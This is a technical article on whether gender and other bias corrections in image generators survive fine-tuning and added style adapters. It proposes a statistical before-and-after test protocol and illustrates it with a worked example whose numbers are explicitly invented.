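Training a model to generate images faster can also change what it produces by default. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 fast image generators with the slower models they are meant to replace, mainly measuring which colors each produces when the prompt leaves the color open. About a quarter of the objects generated by one fast model, Turbo, would have to change color to match the slower model's mix, compared with only about 5% for another, LCM. The backgrounds also shifted more with Turbo than with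 LCM. Colors and backgrounds aren't demographic attributes, so this is only indirect evidence about gender or race.

### Does a bias correction survive?

He and colleagues also used UCE to correct gender bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the corrected model. Their results are direct evidence of how fine-tuning affects a bias correction, but because they used UCE, only indirect evidence about corrections made with a LoRA adapter.

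The table gives average bias scores, with the published figures again read as shares. With 30 images per profession, even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.14.

| Later fine-tuning | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| DreamBooth | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| DoRA | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| All weights | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| LoRA | 0.59 | 0.28 |

Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the correction, but roughly half to three quarters of the benefit remained. He et al.'s claim that edits "generally fail to persist" is too strong for these results. The correction also partly survives if the published figures really are distances from an even split, because the averages after fine-tuning are then 0.49 to 0.61 with the correction and 0.71 to 0.78 without it.

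Their measure of persistence makes the loss look larger than it is. They take the absolute difference between the corrected model's figure before and after fine-tuning, so a change towards balance counts as much as a change away from it. The average difference was 0.057 for DreamBooth and 0.115 for each of the other methods. But even two batches of 30 images from the same balanced model would differ by about 0.10 on average. The largest difference was for teachers after LoRA fine-tuning, when the figure fell from 0.53 to 0.24. This wasn't a return to the old skew, because the original model's figure was 0.56.

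The DreamBooth run also gives an idea of how much the figures vary by chance. According to He and colleagues, it trained only a new word and froze the rest of the model, so a prompt without that word should give the same gender balance as before. But in the uncorrected model, the figure for lawyers rose from 0.45 to 0.62 and the one for hairdressers fell from 0.83 to 0.70. Changes of similar size in the other runs could easily be chance as well.

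It's also unclear which weights the LoRA and DoRA runs changed. He and colleagues write in one place that these runs trained only the text encoder, and in another that they froze it. If the runs trained only the text encoder, they didn't change the cross-attention weights that UCE had rewritten, so we would expect much of the correction to survive. If they trained the U-Net, they may have changed those weights, and the correction's partial survival would be more impressive.

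A correction for unsafe content seems to have held up less well. On 50 prompts, human raters counted 10 unsafe pictures from the original model, 2 from the corrected one, and between 5 and 11 after further fine-tuning. Some of the increase may come from the model's safety filter, which blacked out fewer pictures after fine-tuning, leaving more for the raters to judge. The Naruto pictures weren't chosen to affect safety, so a correction can weaken without anyone intending it.

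### Adding a second adapter

Instead of retraining a corrected model, a user may simply switch on a second adapter. As *ZipLoRA* (2023) explains, the most common way to combine adapters is to add up their updates, each multiplied by a strength that the user chooses:

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

If the first update corrects a bias and the second adds a style, the result for a given prompt depends on whether the second update opposes the first.

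Suppose one number in a layer's output controls how often the generated person is a man. At 0 the split is even, and higher numbers mean more men. The layer computes this number as a weighted sum of two inputs. The first is 1 for any prompt about a carpenter, and the second is 1 only if the prompt asks for anime style. The base model's weights are 3 and 0, so a carpenter prompt produces a 3. The correction adds −3 and 0 to those weights, which brings the result to 0. The table shows what happens when a style adapter adds its own update.

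| Style adapter's update | "carpenter" | "carpenter, anime style" | Effect on the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | Left alone |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 | Weakened only for anime prompts |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | Weakened for both prompts |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 | Canceled |

The second case would be easy to miss, because a test that used only the plain carpenter prompt would still find an even split.

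The adapters' strengths also matter. If the user runs both adapters at half strength, the correction shrinks to −1.5 and the carpenter's score is 1.5, even if the style adapter has no effect on gender.

In a real model, the two adapters may also change different parts of the model. If the correction is in the text encoder and the style is in the U-Net, they never update the same matrix. The text encoder still produces corrected vectors for the prompt, but a U-Net adapter trained mostly on pictures of male characters could still make the model draw more men from those vectors.

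Adapters for subjects and styles often interfere with each other. According to *FREE-Switch* (2026), simply adding the two often distorts the subject or dilutes the style, and *K-LoRA* (2025) describes similar losses with more elaborate merging methods. *FouRA* (2024) found that the effects of two LoRA adapters were more entangled than those of two FouRA adapters. These comparisons concern subjects, styles and image edits, so they don't show how much of a gender or race correction would be lost.

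No published test seems to combine a style adapter with a debiasing adapter and measure the resulting demographic balance. The closest evidence comes from *LightFair*, which reports that its method works alongside other debiasing methods. That is an easier case because those methods share a goal, whereas a style adapter may counteract the debiasing.

Researchers have combined debiasing adapters with adapters for other tasks in language models. *MAFIA* (2024) keeps the debiasing adapter frozen while training a new adapter for the task. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) trains the adapters separately, then trains an extra layer to combine them. Its combined model revealed less about protected attributes such as gender than a fully fine-tuned model did, and performed about as well on its tasks.

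An image generator could use the same approach, but freezing the correction would protect only the correction's own weights. The new adapter could still learn an update that counteracts the correction, and ordinary training would encourage this if most of the people in the style pictures are men.

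## Designing a before-and-after test

Several tests of LoRA corrections changed two things at once. Sagar and colleagues both added an adapter and restarted their search before the failure peak moved, and Plitsis and colleagues tested each model on its own set of prompts found by search. A cleaner test would keep the prompts, starting noise and counting method the same, so that only the adapter differs.

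Any fine-tuning changes the images somewhat, whether or not it aims to correct a bias. This protocol therefore compares the base model, the tuned model, and a control model, which is the base model with an adapter trained in the same way but without the correction.

### Fixing the prompts before training

Researchers should choose the test prompts before training, because someone who picks them after seeing the tuned model's images may favor prompts where the correction worked. They should also keep close copies of the test prompts out of the training data. Five sets of prompts cover the main ways a correction can fail.

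| Prompt set | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New words in the trained template | "a photo of the face of a beekeeper, a person" | Other occupations |
| New templates | "a beekeeper checking a hive" | Other wording |
| Real user prompts | Captions and requests that mention an unspecified person | Ordinary use |
| Prompts that name a group | "a male beekeeper", "a female beekeeper" | Whether the model still follows instructions |
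| Searched prompts | Whatever a search program finds | Skew that nobody expected |

The first two sets should use the same occupations, so that any difference between them comes from the wording. Even tiny changes in wording can matter. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label images that Stable Diffusion generated from four neutral prompts. The share of women was 19% for "a photo with the face of an individual" and 55% for "a photo with the face of a person".

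Results from a template prompt also don't reliably show how a model draws the same person in a scene. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 3 to make images for 246 subjects, once with "a photo of" and once in a short scene. The direction and strength of the stereotype differed between the two prompts about twice as much as chance would explain. Hints in the scenes explain only part of this difference, because it remained in scenes that a language model had judged free of hints. Researchers can do a similar check on their own test prompts by having someone who hasn't seen the images mark each prompt that hints at a gender. They can then report separate results for an engineer at a desk and an engineer in a red dress.

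The test should also report results for longer prompts separately. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of complexity: an occupation alone, an occupation with one named attribute, the same with an activity added, and a long description written by a language model. Across eight recent image generators, the skew increased with complexity, so a correction that works only on short prompts would miss some of the worst cases.

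Prompts that name a group should come in pairs, one that fits the stereotype and one that goes against it. Dai and colleagues built 1,831 sets of three prompts, such as one for a mover, one for a male mover and one for a female mover. In the scenes where the generator Qwen-Image produced the stereotype most consistently, it followed 97% of requests that matched the stereotype but only 54% of those that contradicted it. An adapter could narrow or widen this gap, and a test that used only prompts for male movers would not detect either change.

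When a prompt names an attribute, the bias score should leave out that attribute but include the others. Park, An and colleagues found that naming one attribute made others more skewed. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

### Searching each model and swapping the prompts

The search needs the finished model, so researchers can fix the search procedure in advance but not the prompts it will find. Each model should get the same number of runs, candidate prompts and images per candidate, and the same stopping rule. If small classifiers guide the search, as in the work of Plitsis and colleagues, each model needs classifiers trained on its own images.

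The test should then run every prompt found through all three models. Any prompt whose outputs are more skewed in the tuned model than in the base model is a possible case of displacement.

This cross-test needs fresh starting noise because a search picks prompts that scored badly, and some of them did so by luck. Dai and colleagues selected prompts whose images leaned towards a stereotype, then made new images for 300 of them. The average lean fell from 1.73 to 1.20 points, with each image scored from 0 to 5, although the model had not changed. If researchers reused the search images for the tuned model but made new ones for the base model, this effect alone could look like displacement.

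Searching a model also favors prompts that are more skewed in that model than in others, and fresh noise doesn't remove this selection effect. After any fine-tuning, some prompts will be a little worse and others a little better, and a search will find the worse ones. The control model shows how large this effect is. If prompts found on the control model are 0.04 more skewed there than in the base model, an increase of 0.04 for prompts found on the tuned model isn't evidence against the correction.

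Searching the unchanged base model twice also helps, because the differences between the two lists of prompts show how much a list varies without fine-tuning.

A good control adapter has the same rank as the debiasing adapter, sits in the same layers and trains for the same number of steps on the same prompts. For the method of Shen and colleagues, dropping the loss that balances the groups wouldn't work well. The adapter starts with no effect on the images, so the loss for preserving them is already at its minimum and the adapter would learn little. A better control keeps the balancing loss but sets its target to the base model's shares for each occupation. If the base model draws 90% men for carpenters, the control trains towards 90% men. For an adapter trained on pictures from another generator, the control could use pictures from that generator with the base model's gender split.

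An experiment by Plitsis and colleagues shows why the adapters being compared need the same amount of training. They trained the text-encoder adapter for another 2,000 steps on prompts found by their search. When they searched again for prompts that favor men, the result was 47% men, compared with 71% for an adapter trained only on standard occupation prompts. Training on the searched prompts probably helped, but it is unclear from the paper whether the comparison adapter also had the extra 2,000 steps. Prompts used in training also can't serve as a test, so the new model needs a new search.

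Each kind of adapter should be trained at least two or three times, because one run may turn out better or worse than usual. The searches are fairly quick. Plitsis and colleagues needed about 2.4 minutes per prompt on an H100 graphics card, or about four hours for 100 prompts.

A different kind of search would make the test stronger. *MineTheGap* (2025) describes one in which a language model writes variations of a prompt, and each variation is compared with images generated from the original prompt. A variation that matches no image points to something the generator leaves out. Because this method doesn't start from a fixed list of groups, it could find skew in attributes the researchers hadn't thought to measure.

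### Noise, prompts and uncertainty

For each prompt, all three models should start from the same noise. The researcher can then count how many images changed from a man to a woman and how many changed the other way. If 20 images change in each direction, the gender balance stays the same, so comparing only the totals would miss the adapter's effect.

Different prompts should use different starting noise. Some noise tends to favor one group, and if every prompt uses the same few draws, that bias affects them all. Dai and colleagues used the same three seeds throughout. In their results, one seed gave a stereotyped lean on 68% of the prompts and another on 74%. Over 1,831 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between seeds.

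The margin of error depends on what the researchers want to claim. For the 50 occupation templates, Plitsis and colleagues report 53% men in the base model's images, plus or minus two percentage points. That is roughly the margin we would expect from 3,000 independent images. It is reasonable for a claim about those 50 occupations, but not for one about occupations in general, because a different 50 could give a very different average. The scores from Shen and colleagues imply that the male share varies between occupations with a standard deviation of about 36 points. The margin for occupations in general is then

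1.96 × 36 / √50 ≈ 10 points

Making more images per prompt would barely reduce this margin. Only more prompts would.

A simple way to calculate such a margin is to bootstrap over prompts, as Dai and colleagues did. For a before-and-after test, the researcher first calculates the change in score for each of the 50 prompts. A program then draws 50 prompts at random from that set, allowing repeats, and averages their changes. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. All the images for a prompt stay together, so the interval includes the variation between prompts.

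Results for single prompts need more caution. If the adapter has no effect on any of 200 prompts, a test with the usual 5% threshold will still flag about ten of them, roughly five as worse. Researchers should retest the prompts flagged as worse, using new noise, before calling any of the declines displacement.

### The score that a balanced model gets by chance

An unbiased generator rarely produces an exactly even batch. In a batch of two images, both people are the same gender half the time, for a bias score of 1, and different genders the other half, for a score of 0. The unbiased generator therefore has an average bias score of 0.5.

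For an even number of images, n, and two groups, the average score of a balanced generator is

floor = (number of ways to choose n/2 images from n) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2 / πn)

At 60 images this gives 0.10, and at 160 images it gives 0.06. With K groups, the difference between two groups' shares has a variance of 2/(Kn). The average size of a normally distributed difference is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the floor becomes

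floor ≈ √(4 / πKn)

| Images per prompt | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The floor is at least half of each bias score for the joint adapter of Shen and colleagues. Plitsis and colleagues and Park, An and colleagues used ten images per prompt. With that many, a balanced model would still score 0.25 for gender. Ten images per prompt are enough to estimate an average share over many prompts, but not to judge a single prompt.

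Simply subtracting the floor would correct too much, because chance inflates large scores much less than small ones. At 60 images, a generator that draws 60% men has a true score of 0.20 and an average measured score of 0.21. Squaring the scores avoids this problem. If g is the true gap and s the measured one, then on average

s² = g² + (1 − g²) / n

so the researcher can estimate g² for each prompt as (ns² − 1) / (n − 1), average the results over all prompts, and take the square root. Some estimates for single prompts will be negative, and they have to stay in the average.

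Shen and colleagues report both the average gender score and its spread, which is enough to apply this formula. The typical gap is 0.72 for the base model, 0.25 for the adapter trained on gender alone and 0.16 for the joint adapter. These gaps correspond to splits of about 86 to 14, 63 to 37 and 58 to 42, so some skew remains even after correcting for chance.

Proving that a bias is gone takes more images than showing that it has shrunk. To show that one occupation is within Friedrich and colleagues' margin of four points, the confidence interval around its share has to fit between 46% and 54%. Even if the batch splits in half, that takes 600 images. A balanced generator would need well over 1,000 to pass reliably. Researchers could make that many for a few important occupations and rely on averages for the rest.

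### Correcting for classifier errors

The attribute classifier adds errors of its own. Let w be the true share of women. Let a be the share of women whom the classifier labels correctly (its sensitivity) and b the share of men whom it labels correctly (its specificity). The classifier's count of women includes the women it gets right and the men it gets wrong:

q = wa + (1 − w)(1 − b)

Solving for w gives the true share:

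w = (q − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

Teo and colleagues use this formula in their method, CLEAM (classifier error-aware measurement). CLIP labeled 20.3% of their images for "an individual" as women. It labels 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men correctly, so q = 0.203, a = 0.998 and b = 0.975. With these rounded figures, the formula gives 18.3%. Teo and colleagues report 18.7%, and a hand count gave 18.6%.

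The correction is small here but can be much larger. Teo and colleagues also tested StyleGAN2, an older face generator whose images were 64% women according to human labelers. A classifier that correctly labeled 80% of women and 92% of men counted only 53% women. The true bias score was 0.28, but the measured score would have been 0.06, which would look like an even split. Even a classifier with an average accuracy of 97% was off by three percentage points.

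CLEAM also gives an interval, but it is too narrow for a claim about the generator. CLEAM drew 30 batches of 400 images from only about 2,000 labeled Stable Diffusion images, so the same images appeared many times. The interval also treats the classifier's error rates as known exactly. With a less accurate classifier, the correction adds uncertainty. If a and b are both 70%, dividing by 0.4 makes the interval two and a half times as wide.

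The main danger in a before-and-after test is that the classifier's error rates change between the two measurements. Teo and colleagues found that a classifier was about as accurate on generated images as on real photographs. But none of their generators had been trained to change a classifier's output, and such training can produce faces that the classifier misreads. In the invented example below, 10% of mechanics are women and the classifier recognizes 98% of the women, both before and after tuning.

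| Model | True share of women | Men mistaken for women | Classifier's count of women | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 3% | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| Tuned | 10% | 15% | 23.3% | 0.53 |

The score falls by almost a third, although the model draws exactly as many women as before. Correcting the tuned model's count with the old error rates would still give the wrong share of women, 21%, while the new error rates give the correct 10%. Researchers therefore have to measure the classifier's errors separately on images from each model.

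### Human labels and unclear images

Measuring those error rates requires human labelers. Several people should label a random sample of images from the three models, in mixed order and without knowing which model made each image or what the classifier decided. If the sample includes 200 images of men from one model and the classifier gets 9% of them wrong, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 13%, which is precise enough to detect a large change.

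A second automatic judge is useful but can't replace human raters. Dai and colleagues tried to reduce stereotypes in Qwen-Image's pictures by adjusting the prompt's vectors, and scored each picture on both bias and match to the prompt. When the judge was one model that reads images and text, the best method raised the combined score by 13.5 points. With another model as judge, the score fell by 2.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Measured bias fell with both judges, but the overall gain depended on which one was used. The second judge was more independent of the experiment but agreed less well with human raters, so its scores weren't clearly more reliable.

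Labelers need the option to answer "unclear" or "no face", and the report should give the share of such images for each model, because it can be large. When Plitsis and colleagues used plain prompts for a person with an object, the classifier counted 10% men and no women, so about 90% of the images apparently had no face that it could classify. A gender percentage based only on the classified images would describe very little of what the prompts produced.

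A simple check is to count all the unclear images first as men and then as women. Suppose 100 images show 45 men, 35 women and 20 people whose gender is unclear. Men make up 56% of the clear images, but the true figure could be from 45% to 65%. If the ranges for the base and tuned models overlap a lot, the apparent improvement may come from a change in which faces are clear. Some commercial generators also refuse certain requests, and those refusals need a separate count. In tests by Dai and colleagues, one generator returned no image 21% of the time.

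### Side effects and choosing a checkpoint

The same images can show whether other attributes changed. If the fine-tuning targets gender bias, the researchers should at least measure race and age, and label clothing and setting in a sample. They should compare the tuned model with the control model, since any fine-tuning might alter these attributes a little. Prompts without people can reveal damage to unrelated pictures.

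A before-and-after test needs to report bias and quality separately. One of the methods that Dai and colleagues tested lowered the average stereotype rating from 3.4 to 1.0 out of 5, by far the largest drop. But only 23% of the images still showed what the prompt asked for, down from 87.5%, so the rating fell mostly because the model was drawing something else.

Choosing which version of the adapter to test can also bias the result. Shen and colleagues had 50 saved versions of their gender adapter to choose from, and their ten validation occupations are the right prompts for choosing one. Choosing by test score would favor versions that scored well by chance. If all 50 versions had a true gender score of 0.20 on 50 test occupations, the best-scoring one would look about 0.04 better than the average one, which is more than the difference between some of the published methods.

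### A worked example

Suppose a team trains an adapter to balance gender, using the template "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". The numbers in this example are invented. The team chooses 50 new occupations, 50 prompts that put the same occupations in other templates, 50 user prompts and 50 prompts that name a gender. It also runs four searches, two on the base model and one on each of the other two models, and each search finds 40 prompts. Half of each search is for prompts that produce men, and half is for prompts that produce women.

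With 100 images per prompt from each of the three models, the test needs 108,000 images. At three seconds per image, that takes about 90 hours on one GPU, roughly a quarter of the GPU time that Shen and colleagues used to train one adapter.

The team starts with the mechanic prompt. The classifier counts 8 women among the base model's 100 images and 44 among the tuned model's. Both models started from the same noise, so the team can match the images. It finds that 38 changed from a man to a woman and 2 changed from a woman to a man. The control model's images include 9 women, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the change.

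Next, people label 400 images from each model. The classifier gets 97% of women right in every model. It also gets 97% of men right in the base and control models, but only 91% in the tuned model. The formula then gives

base model: (0.08 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 5% women

tuned model: (0.44 − 0.09) / 0.88 = 40% women

The tuned model did improve, but its corrected score is 0.20, not the 0.12 that the classifier reported. The classifier counted 56% women in the tuned model's images of receptionists, but the corrected figure is 53%. The same error made receptionists look less balanced than they were and the other occupation look more balanced, so averaging the two would have hidden most of the error.

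The team corrects all the scores in this way and averages them. The last column gives the difference between the tuned and control models, with a 95% interval from a bootstrap over prompts.

| Prompts | Base | Control | Tuned | Tuned minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New occupations, trained template | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.50 (−0.57 to −0.43) |
| Same occupations, new templates | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.33 | −0.28 (−0.35 to −0.21) |
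| User prompts | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.02) |
| Found by searching the base model | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | −0.28 (−0.36 to −0.20) |
| Found by searching the control model | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.49 | −0.31 (−0.39 to −0.23) |
| Found by searching the tuned model | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |

On the trained template, the adapter removed most of the skew. A balanced model would score about 0.08 with 100 images, so the adapter's score of 0.15 includes some remaining bias, which the results for mechanics confirm. With new templates, about half of the skew remains. For user prompts, the interval ranges from a useful improvement to a slight worsening, so the team would need more of these prompts to tell whether the correction works there.

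The prompts found by searching the tuned model show displacement. Their average skew score is 0.46 in the base model and 0.62 in the tuned model, an increase of 0.16. Prompts found by searching the control model scored only 0.04 higher there than in the base model, so the selection effect explains only a small part of the increase. One of the prompts found on the tuned model describes a volunteer reading to children. The base model drew women 55% of the time for this prompt, and the tuned model drew them 85% of the time.

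The worst prompts the search found had an average score of 0.80 on the base model but only 0.62 on the tuned model. The adapter has reduced the most extreme skew while making some other prompts worse, and a test that only compared these two searches would have missed the prompts that got worse. The lack of overlap between the two lists of worst prompts isn't evidence of displacement by itself, because two searches of the unchanged base model also had no prompts in common.

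The share of old people is 20% in the base model, 19% in the control model and 13% in the tuned model. If the interval for the difference between the control and tuned models excludes zero, and the team had set 20% as its target for age, this is displacement to another attribute. Results improved on prompts that name a gender. The tuned model follows 84% of those that go against a stereotype, compared with 71% for the control model, and it follows the rest as well as before.

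The conclusion about this adapter therefore has several parts, each applying to particular prompts and attributes. The table below shows what to conclude from each pattern of results.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the tuned model lies within the chosen margin of the target, and human labels agree | Removal, for those prompts and that attribute |
| The tuned model is less skewed than the base and control models but still outside the margin | Residual bias |
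| The skew is gone on the trained template but remains with other wording | Removal on the template, residual bias elsewhere |
| With fresh noise, some prompts are more skewed in the tuned model than in the base model, by more than the control explains | Displacement to other prompts |
| An attribute outside the training moves further from its target than in the control model | Displacement to another attribute |
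| The search finds new worst prompts, but they are no more skewed than in the base model | Existing bias that the first search missed |
| The control model changes as much as the tuned model | An effect of fine-tuning in general, not of the correction |
| The classifier's score falls, but the human count stays the same | A change in the measurement, not in the people shown |
| The score falls while many more images become unclear | Undecided until people have labeled the unclear images |
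| The interval includes both no change and a change large enough to matter | Undecided until the test includes more prompts |
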